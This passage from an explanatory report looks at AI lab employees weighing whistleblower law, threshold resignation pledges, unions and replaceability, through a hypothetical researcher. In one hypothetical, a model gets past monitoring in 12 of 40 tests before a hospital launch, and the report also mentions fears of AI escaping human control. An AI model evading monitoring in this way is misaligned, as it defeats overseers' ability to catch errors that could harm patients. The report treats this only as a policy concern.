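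Ruth can report to a supervisor or to a public body, including Congress, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger or a reasonable fear that managers will destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, she has two years to sue for reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, and can seek punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. Threatening to report a worker to the immigration authorities also counts as retaliation, which could matter a great deal to Ruth.

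New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but section 740 also protects employees who report that a company has broken the Act's safety rules.

Illinois offers protection similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Any duties in the state's frontier AI law add to the breaches employees can report.

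Both laws have one large limitation, which is that most people who build frontier models in the United States work in California.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The AI Act extends that protection to reports about breaches of the Act itself, starting in August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't cover relatives and colleagues, because both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

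The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can report internally, to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Once she shows that she reported and suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. National law sets the compensation, so it varies by country.

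The directive protects a warning about danger only if it reports a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes it a breach to ignore some dangers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health or safety. An employee who reports that her company is ignoring such a risk is therefore reporting a breach, even if no rule mentions the particular danger. But the Act largely leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a warning about a model that only the company's own staff use.

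The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. She normally has to report to an authority first and give it time, usually three months, to take appropriate action. She can go straight to the public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. That exception seems to fit an AI launch that an employee reasonably believes is that dangerous, though it is unclear how readily courts would apply it.

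A Californian engineer can also report to the AI Office. But the office can't stop her employer from dismissing her, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among those she can warn.

### Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added the rules on protected disclosures to the Employment Rights Act. The rules protect employees and many other workers, including agency staff. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it points to a listed problem, such as a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation.

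The danger must exist already or be "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* read as more probable than not. The worker has to believe that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to be hurt. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% can therefore meet this requirement, because someone with a 10% chance of being killed is plainly in danger already.

The legal obligation can come from foreign law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who reasonably believes her company has broken California's SB 53 can rely on that breach for protection in Britain.

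The conditions become stricter as the audience widens:

- To tell her employer or a lawyer, she needs little beyond the basic conditions.
- To tell an official body on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, but members of Parliament are on the list.
- To tell a newspaper, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. She usually has to have raised the matter before, or reasonably fear punishment or a cover-up if she does. The law relaxes these last requirements for an exceptionally serious failure.

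A worker who loses her job mainly because of a protected disclosure can win compensation without the usual cap, even if she was dismissed in her first week. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the case is decided. That short deadline is a good reason to find a lawyer before making the disclosure.

### The federal bill

The United States has no whistleblower law written for AI, and the closest federal protection for private-sector employees often comes from securities law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, employees of listed companies can report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its staff a protection they had lacked. But if the company had described a dangerous model honestly to investors, an employee would have nothing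 to report under that law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with both Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, would go much further. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report any of three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
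- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, which was the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI.

Under the bill, an employee needs only a reasonable belief to be protected. She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone in the company who can act on the problem. The bill doesn't protect reports to the press.

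Courts have already applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government staff. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that too few officers were patrolling. A federal board ordered her reinstatement in 2011, after a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. By those criteria, an employee has a good claim if she can identify a faulty model and a launch date. It is much harder to meet them with a prediction that AI will escape human control some time in the next decade.

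Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee who faces retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. She could win reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into arbitration first. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for bringing a claim. But the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives employees 90 days, so someone who relies on the six-year period could miss the deadline for the initial complaint.

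The doubled pay would deter a developer more if courts counted shares. Suppose our employee at month 12 earns $300,000 a year in salary and $300,000 a month in shares, and waits two years for a judgment. Twice her lost salary is $1.2 million, and twice her lost shares would be another $14.4 million. The bill doesn't mention equity, but legislators could easily add it.

The bill has made slow progress. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chair received a letter of support from 22 organisations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already included them.

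In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported that it was still pending on 5 November. Congress had not settled the defence bill by 1 December either. In its account of the negotiations, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to China but doesn't mention whistleblowers. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the whistleblower bill lapses and somebody has to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Coons and others in the party already support the bill, so it could well return. But an employee who speaks out in December 2026 can't rely on it.

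### Whether Congress could weaken the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for state AI laws they could challenge. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the larger threat to the state protections is a federal statute that overrides them. The Great American AI Act, which two members of the House published as a draft in June 2026, would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the two members, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft also contains its own whistleblower protections.

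By November, Trahan was rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which the podcaster Rob Wiblin criticised because it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state laws.

A federal law could weaken state whistleblower protections without mentioning whistleblowers. If it stopped California from requiring developers to follow their safety frameworks, Section 1102.5 would remain in force but would no longer help an employee who reported that her company had broken its framework, because she wouldn't be reporting a violation of state law. New York's protection for warnings about danger would be more likely to survive, because it is a general employment law and doesn't regulate AI.

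Grassley's bill wouldn't fully replace the protections California lost. It covers breaches of federal law and unaddressed dangers, so it wouldn't cover a broken promise that involved neither. An employee who wants better protection should check whether a federal bill removes existing protections as well as what it adds.

### Three reports compared

The three reports below are hypothetical. In each, the employee works where the law applies, reasonably believes what she says, and reports to an official body the law allows her to approach.

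- **The broken promise.** A large developer's published safety framework requires outside experts to test each model before launch. The company skipped the test.
- **The dangerous result.** A model got past monitoring in 12 of 40 tests. A hospital group will soon use it to manage drug orders, and the employee thinks a hidden error could kill up to ten patients. The company has broken no rule that she knows of.
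- **The general fear.** The whole industry is building more powerful models faster than it can learn to control them.

| | Broken promise | Dangerous result | General fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Yes, for any employee | No, the harm is too small | No |
| **New York** | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes | No, it isn't specific |
| **Illinois** | Yes, if the law there makes the promise binding | Yes | No, it isn't specific |
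| **European Union** | Probably, if the test was part of complying with the AI Act | Doubtful, because ten deaths may not be a systemic risk | No |
| **Britain** | Yes, if the law of any country required the test | Yes | Probably not, without facts to support it |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley** | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | No |
| **Proposed federal act** | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a danger unaddressed | Yes, if the company fails to respond | No |

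In San Francisco, an employee who reports a skipped test has better protection than one who reports a fault that could kill ten people, which is hard to defend. The employee reporting the fault might find another law that the hospital launch would break, perhaps one on medical devices, but she would need a lawyer's help.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who voices a general fear about the industry, as Jacob Coxon and many others have. This makes some sense, because an agency can investigate a skipped test but can do little with an opinion about the industry. Such an employee depends on her contract and her employer's tolerance for protection. In California, she also has some protection if she campaigns for a law to slow development, because employers there may not punish political activity, though this doesn't entitle her to reveal secrets.

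### The arguments over scope

Critics of SB 53 have a strong case. The law leaves out contractors, whom companies often hire to attack models to find weaknesses. It also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong, since every employee can report a broken safety framework. But someone who has to work out whether she is a covered employee, and whether a single incident might kill more than 50 people, may well keep quiet.

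The official who receives a protected report may be unable to act on it. LawAI found that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and no federal body has established authority over these risks. So a covered employee could lawfully report a catastrophic danger and the launch could still go ahead.

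Employers have reasonable objections to broader laws too. A report about a new model design may contain secrets worth billions of dollars. A detailed list of ways to get past a company's monitoring would help an attacker, and a government office that collects such lists becomes a target for spies. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also make a report to protect herself, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to defend an ordinary dismissal.

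SB 53 partly addresses these objections. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. It also lets companies discipline a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct. These provisions answer the objections well for confidential reports, and the remaining risk is mainly a reason for agencies to improve their security. The employers' objections are much stronger against publication.

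The best reform would probably let more people report more kinds of danger, but only to a few well-equipped agencies. They could go public only if those agencies failed to act. The companies could hardly object that this exposes their secrets to rivals, and the reform would address most of the critics' complaints.

### Where a whistleblower can get help

Several nonprofits help people who are considering a report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This suits someone who doesn't yet know whether what she has seen is dangerous. Psst offers an encrypted "digital safe" where technology workers can leave information. Its lawyers can look for matching accounts from others, so that nobody has to come forward alone. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and practical support.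 In the United States, the Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers, and in Britain the charity Protect runs a free legal advice line.

Contacting one of these groups usually isn't a protected disclosure, unless Ruth is asking a lawyer for legal advice. She should therefore use her own phone and computer, and describe her situation only in general terms until she has spoken to a lawyer. For example, she could say that a test produced a worrying result without giving the figure or describing the model. She should first ask the lawyer which official body she can safely tell, because she could lose the protection by reporting to the wrong one.

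### When going public is right

The law can forbid a disclosure that is morally right, and it can protect one that is foolish. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known moral test in the early 1980s, when he was writing about engineers and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. He held that an employee may go public if three conditions are met:

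1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to its employees or the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board if possible.

She is required to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
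5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

If Ruth has told her manager about the dangerous test result, made a formal report and written to the board, and the company has replied that it accepts the risk, the second and third conditions are met. The first is less clear, because De George wrote about harm that a company *will* do, and Ruth knows only that the model might kill patients. It seems right to count a serious risk, though, since an engineer shouldn't have to wait until she is certain that a bridge will fall. It is therefore permissible for Ruth to go public. If the launch were two days away, it would be unreasonable to make her wait for the next board meeting.

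It is harder to say that she must report. She has a documented result, but she can't lawfully take the documents home, and an impartial observer might want more than 40 tests. Whether she meets the fifth condition depends on where she takes the warning. Suppose she puts the chance of a fatal error at 10%, with ten deaths if it happens, so the launch would cause one death on average. She thinks a confidential report to a health regulator has a 40% chance of stopping the launch, and a newspaper story 60%. The report would then save 0.4 lives on average and the story 0.6.

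The extra 0.2 lives matter, but in the United States she would probably lose her legal protection by going to a newspaper, and attackers could learn from the story how to get past the monitor. She should go to the regulator first. If the regulator does nothing and the launch is close, going to the newspaper may be the only way left to protect the patients. British and EU law follow roughly the same order, from the company to the authorities to the public, with exceptions for emergencies.

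In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected to De George's account. He argued that real whistleblowers often don't prevent any harm, and that many have little reason to expect that they will. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger and who testified about the decision after the explosion had killed seven people. On De George's test, it is hard to see what harm Boisjoly was preventing. Davis argued instead that whistleblowers act to end their own complicity, meaning their share of responsibility for a wrong done mainly by others.

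On Davis's account, an employee must reveal what she knows, to the public or to a suitable representative of it, if:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation she voluntarily belongs to;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

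Ruth tuned the model that the hospitals will use, so her work contributes to whatever it does there. If launching it is seriously wrong, Davis would require her to speak even if she expected to be ignored. Resigning quietly wouldn't be enough, because the hospitals would still use the model she helped train. A colleague on another project who saw the test result wouldn't have this duty, though he might have an ordinary duty to warn people in danger.

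Davis's account avoids a problem with De George's fifth condition, which lets a company weaken its employees' duty to speak by becoming very good at ignoring criticism. But Davis's account is a poor guide to how Ruth should speak. She could end her complicity by publishing the full test method, even if this helped attackers and did nothing for the patients. Her duty also depends on whether the model is actually unsafe, which she can't know before the launch.

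Both philosophers would accept a report to the regulator as a first step, since the regulator acts for the public. They disagree about what Ruth must do if the regulator takes no action and she expects a newspaper story to change nothing. De George would let her stay silent, while Davis would still require her to speak, even though she would probably lose her job and her visa. For someone in Ruth's position, De George's answer is more reasonable. But if she had permanent residence and $3.7 million, the harm to her would be a much weaker excuse, and even a small chance of saving the patients could require her to speak.

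## Acting together with colleagues

A company can usually absorb one resignation. If Ruth leaves a team of 40, her colleagues cover her work until the company hires someone else. If 15 of them leave together, the team loses much of what it knows about its training system, and those who remain may be too busy to teach newcomers. Managers who ignored Ruth's 12 test failures would find it much harder to ignore 15 resignations.

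But if it takes fifteen resignations to stop a project, the first person to resign gives up her unvested shares and changes little, so everyone would rather wait for others to leave first. Colleagues also can't tell who is waiting and who is content. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, an employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." A worried researcher outside that chat might have thought almost nobody shared her concerns.

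Outsiders can also exploit this ignorance. During a dispute over military AI in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter accusing US officials of playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

### A pledge that binds only in numbers

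Employees who are afraid to resign first could make a threshold pledge, in which each person promises to resign only if enough others promise too. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose a project needs 40 people and stalls if 15 leave. A lawyer collects signatures, and nobody has to resign until 15 people have signed. Ruth is one of the 40, and each of the other 39 signs independently with probability 0.35. Her signature decides the matter only if exactly 14 of the others sign. The chance of that is

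C(39,14) × 0.35¹⁴ × 0.65²⁵ ≈ 0.13,

where C(39,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 people from 39, about 15 billion.

Ruth's 13% chance of deciding the outcome is high for one person in 40 because the threshold is close to the number of colleagues likely to sign (35% of 39, or between 13 and 14). If each colleague signed with probability 0.2, her chance would be about 1%.

The pledge protects her from leaving alone, but she may still be tempted to let others resign instead. If she signs, there is a 51% chance that the pledge binds and she has to resign. If she doesn't, there is a 38% chance that 15 others sign, so that the project stalls and she keeps her shares. So signing makes sense only if she values stalling the project at more than about four times what she would lose by leaving.

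The calculation also assumes that her colleagues decide independently, but they read the same news and talk to each other. Suppose they are equally likely to be all alarmed or all calm, and each signs with probability 0.5 if alarmed and 0.2 if calm. The average probability is still 0.35, but the number of signatures will usually be well above or well below 15. Ruth's signature then decides the outcome less than 2% of the time.

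People also copy each other, so one signature can have a much larger effect. If Ruth is widely respected and signs openly, she might raise everyone else's probability of signing from 0.35 to 0.40.

| How the others decide | Chance the pledge binds if Ruth signs | Chance if she doesn't | Difference she makes | How many times her own loss a stalled project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 0.35 each | 51.3% | 38.2% | 13.1 points | 3.9 |
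| In a shared mood, at 0.5 or 0.2 each | 49.4% | 47.6% | 1.8 points | 27 |
| At 0.35 each, rising to 0.40 if Ruth signs | 75.2% | 38.2% | 37.0 points | 2.0 |

An organiser should therefore approach the most respected people first. A junior researcher whom few would follow may make almost no difference by signing, though if she fears a catastrophe, she might well value a stalled project at more than 27 times her own loss. People also differ in how hard they are to replace, which a simple count doesn't reflect. Three engineers who understand the training system might be able to stall the project by themselves, while 15 recent hires might not.

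### How a pledge can fail

If the list leaks when it has nine names, the company can offer some of the signatories bonuses or move them to other projects. The lawyer can keep the list secret until it has 15 names, but employees then can't see how close it is to 15 or follow a respected colleague's example. Signatories can also change their minds, and a court is very unlikely to make them resign, so an organiser who needs 15 departures should probably collect 20 signatures.

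The company might also dismiss the organisers. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that Google fired US employees in 2024 after they protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Those protests included sit-ins, which gave Google a reason for dismissal that a private list would not. But employees could easily give their company another reason if they discussed a pledge on its messaging system or attached test results to it.

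Even a successful pledge may only move the work to another company. If the 15 researchers join a rival and build the same kind of model there, their old employer loses its lead, but no one is safer. They could prevent this by also promising not to do similar work elsewhere for a year, but signing the pledge would then mean a much greater sacrifice.

No conditional pledge to resign over AI safety seems to have become public at any frontier developer. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because organisers have good reason to keep a pledge secret until it is complete.

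### The revolt at OpenAI

The closest thing to a mass resignation pledge in the AI industry was a response to Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and had nothing to do with slowing AI development. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless all the directors resigned, the company appointed two new independent directors, and Altman returned along with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

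OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats, but Adam D'Angelo stayed, so the staff didn't get everything they had asked for.

These employees had much less to lose by leaving than Ruth would. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised all of them jobs in a new subsidiary. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put it in doubt. The sale went ahead after he returned. Many may have cared more about their colleagues, or about the board's refusal to explain itself, but they didn't have to give up the money to act on those motives.

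The threat also worked without anyone having to carry it out. The letter said only that signatories "may choose to" resign. Business Insider later reported that many hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. Once nearly everyone had signed, those who hadn't were conspicuous. This peer pressure could help a safety campaign too, but the number of signatures would then be a poor measure of what people believed.

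The OpenAI staff revolt is strong evidence that employees acting together can overrule a board, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a project. The signatories wanted to keep doing the same work under the same leader, and if the board had refused, Microsoft would have paid them to do it elsewhere. Employees who wanted OpenAI to train fewer models would have had no such offer and would have put the value of their own shares at risk.

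### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 petition required far less of its signers. On the day it appeared, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would be both technical and political, since governments would need some way to check what companies and other countries were doing. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, goes further than the petition. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories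 wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. He thinks this helped the petition attract people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be needed.

Many of the signatories were senior leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These people help decide how fast their companies move. An engineer who signs is asking for help with a decision she can't make, whereas Amodei could slow Anthropic down now if he were willing to accept the consequences.

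Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition's general aim. According to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Meta declined to comment to Gold. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman did not sign, though he said he agreed with many of the principles. TechCrunch reporter Rebecca Bellan told CBS News that OpenAI hadn't slowed down.

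John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who had assumed that her colleagues weren't worried could now see hundreds of their names on the petition. But signing required little of them, so she can't tell from it how many would give up shares or refuse to work on a model. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names even though the request was mild, perhaps because they feared their employers or just didn't want the attention.

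In September, after Coxon resigned, some employees went further and urged senior executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, the Irish Times reports. Altman told OpenAI staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Two people told the newspaper that the companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to pause. Government help would solve that problem, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that same month that America couldn't pause.

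The clearest gains were in politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said its policies reflected what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a public backlash and expected regulation anyway. The staff probably had some influence, but it is impossible to tell how much of this would have happened without them.

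### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London has gone further than a petition. It grew mainly out of opposition to military contracts, particularly the Israeli military's use of Google's technology, rather than fear of human extinction. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the company who voted supported asking Google to recognise their union and another, Unite, according to Computer Weekly. No turnout figure seems to be public, and because only union members voted, the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

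In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public mediation body (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot of the whole group. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, quotes a CWU official who said Google had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith.

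The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the ballot will cover about 1,200 people, though earlier reports put the figure nearer 1,000. The unions need more votes for recognition than against, and organisers hope at least half the staff will vote.

The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that would let armies automate killing. Google argues that the law limits negotiations to matters such as holiday and hours. The law can force it to discuss only pay, hours and holidays, so the unions could win the ballot and still have no legal power to make Google negotiate about the military contracts. But Google could agree to discuss more. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) lists the allocation of work among the subjects that employers and unions can bargain over.

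Even if Google agreed to a right of refusal, the union probably couldn't enforce it in court. Lewis Silkin explains that most collective agreements in Britain are "binding in honour only", so a union's last resort is industrial action. Such a right would still matter more to someone like Ruth than almost any pay rise, because if the company honoured it, she could stop training a model she thought dangerous without losing her job or her visa.

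Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", which presumably means refusing to do research while staying employed. Strikers can return to work, so they give up much less than they would in a mass resignation. Sofia Liguori, who helped organise the campaign before resigning in October, had already tried something similar alone. HR NEWS reports that the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She later said, "We should have gone on strike this year." She also told Steinhorn that staff had a lot of leverage, but she didn't claim they were close to a strike.

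Under rules in force since 30 October, the union Prospect can meet Google's British employees at the company's offices, and it has a similar deal covering 5,000 people at Meta, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. These agreements are separate from the DeepMind campaign and don't give Prospect the right to negotiate for anyone.

### Organising in the United States

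Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) points out that US labour law can protect as few as two employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Many safety issues also affect workingconditions, such as the size of the safety team or whether models will replace the researchers. The former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, and it already helps employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who weren't leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

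The law gives strikers limited protection. A company generally can't dismiss people for striking over working conditions, but in many cases it can hire permanent replacements. It has much more freedom to dismiss people who strike over a danger to the general public. Astral Codex Ten argues that the weak legal protection matters little, because no company would want to lose dozens of top researchers at once. That is plausible for the people who train the models, but less so for safety staff, since a company in a hurry might launch faster without them. Safety researchers who want to stop a launch therefore need capabilities researchers to join them.

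A campaign that covers several companies could also weaken the race between them. Suppose staff at OpenAI and Anthropic all say they will strike if their employer builds a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Each company's leaders then have less reason to fear that the other will build one first. The threat of a strike reduces the gain from speeding up shown in the earlier table, and if that gain falls far enough, both companies do better by going slowly.

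Employees' organisations can sometimes make such agreements with less risk under competition law than companies can. But the exemption is meant for workers pursuing their own interests, and a court might well refuse to apply it if executives had secretly arranged the deal. Astral Codex Ten admits that its version may be borderline legal. That agreement also wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so staff at two companies could delay the technology but probably not stop it.

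### How long the leverage lasts

Employees can make these threats because companies struggle to replace them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind worries so much about people leaving that it hasn't made layoffs in years. Companies also need to recruit, and Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they respond to criticism partly because they fear talented people will come to see them as the villains.

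But concessions can be lost again, so staff have to be able to defend them years later, after many of the original campaigners have left. In 2018, Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company said it would not renew the contract. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias describes this as a lesson in the power of collective action. Yet in April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google to refuse all classified military work, and the company announced its classified Pentagon contract that same month.

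Automation could weaken their position much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company produced these figures itself, using ratings from its own models. "Led" means that Claude directed the work under human supervision, so the company couldn't necessarily have done without 26% of its researchers. But even if the true figure is half as large, it rose very quickly.

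In the threshold pledge example, the project with 40 people stalls if 15 leave, so it needs at least 26 to keep going. If models take over a quarter of the work and the project then needs only 20 people, 21 have to leave before it stalls. If each of the 40 signs independently with probability 0.35, the chance that enough sign to stall the project falls from 43% to less than 2%. In this example, automating a quarter of the work removes nearly all of the group's power to stall the project, even though people still do most of the work.

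The example assumes that the company uses the models to do the same work with fewer people. The company may instead take on more ambitious projects. The remaining human tasks could then limit how fast those projects move, and the people who do them would become more valuable. People may also have to approve what the models do. If only five people can supervise an automated research programme, two of them might be able to stop it. But a company can more easily afford to make five people very rich than 40, and it will probably choose supervisors it expects to stay.

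Nobody knows how soon this will happen, but Astral Codex Ten says that AI systems capable of improving themselves could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made them replaceable. Waiting for clearer evidence of danger is a problem because some of that evidence may come from models that can already do the employees' jobs. Colleagues who aren't ready to resign could agree now on which findings would make them act, and reconsider that threshold every few months as models take over more of the work.

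## Estimating what staying or leaving changes

Ruth may conclude that her colleagues won't organise in time and that she has to choose alone. She then needs to estimate what leaving would change. A common answer is that it would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else to do the same work.

### If someone else would do the job

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gave this argument its best-known form. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he defended taking a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry to give the money away. He argued that if an idealist turns the job down, the employer hires another candidate, who does about the same harm and probably gives less to charity. The idealist's effect is therefore the difference between her work and the other candidate's, which may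 be close to zero. Whether being replaceable excuses her is a separate, moral question.

80,000 Hours later said it had overstated the point. The next-best candidate is usually worse at the job, and a few star researchers may have no comparable replacement. Hiring a senior researcher can take months, and colleagues lose time to interviews and training. The person who leaves also goes on to do something else, which may matter more than her absence from the company.

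The replacement has to come from somewhere too. If he comes from a rival, the rival now has a vacancy, and the chain continues until someone new enters the field or a company leaves a post empty. Economists can estimate where such chains end. Let *D* be the percentage by which companies cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and *S* the percentage by which more people come forward. When one person leaves the field, the number of people doing the work falls by

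*D* ÷ (*D* + *S*).

If *D* is 1 and *S* is 0.25, the field loses 0.8 of a worker. If *D* is 0.25 and *S* is 1, it loses 0.2. Frontier developers seem willing to pay almost anything for talent, which makes *D* small, but nobody can train an experienced researcher in a year, which makes *S* small too. The true fraction could easily be near 0.8 or 0.2, and it probably falls over time as more students enter the field.

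### An engineer's 53 minutes

Suppose an engineer makes her company 0.1% faster than it would be with her post empty, and a replacement would do 90% as well. If she leaves, the company slows by 0.1% × (1 − 0.9), or 0.01%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company loses about 53 minutes of progress a year.

If the post stays empty for three months, the first-year loss rises to 0.1% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.0325%, or nearly three hours. In that year, the vacancy slows the company more than the replacement's weaker work does.

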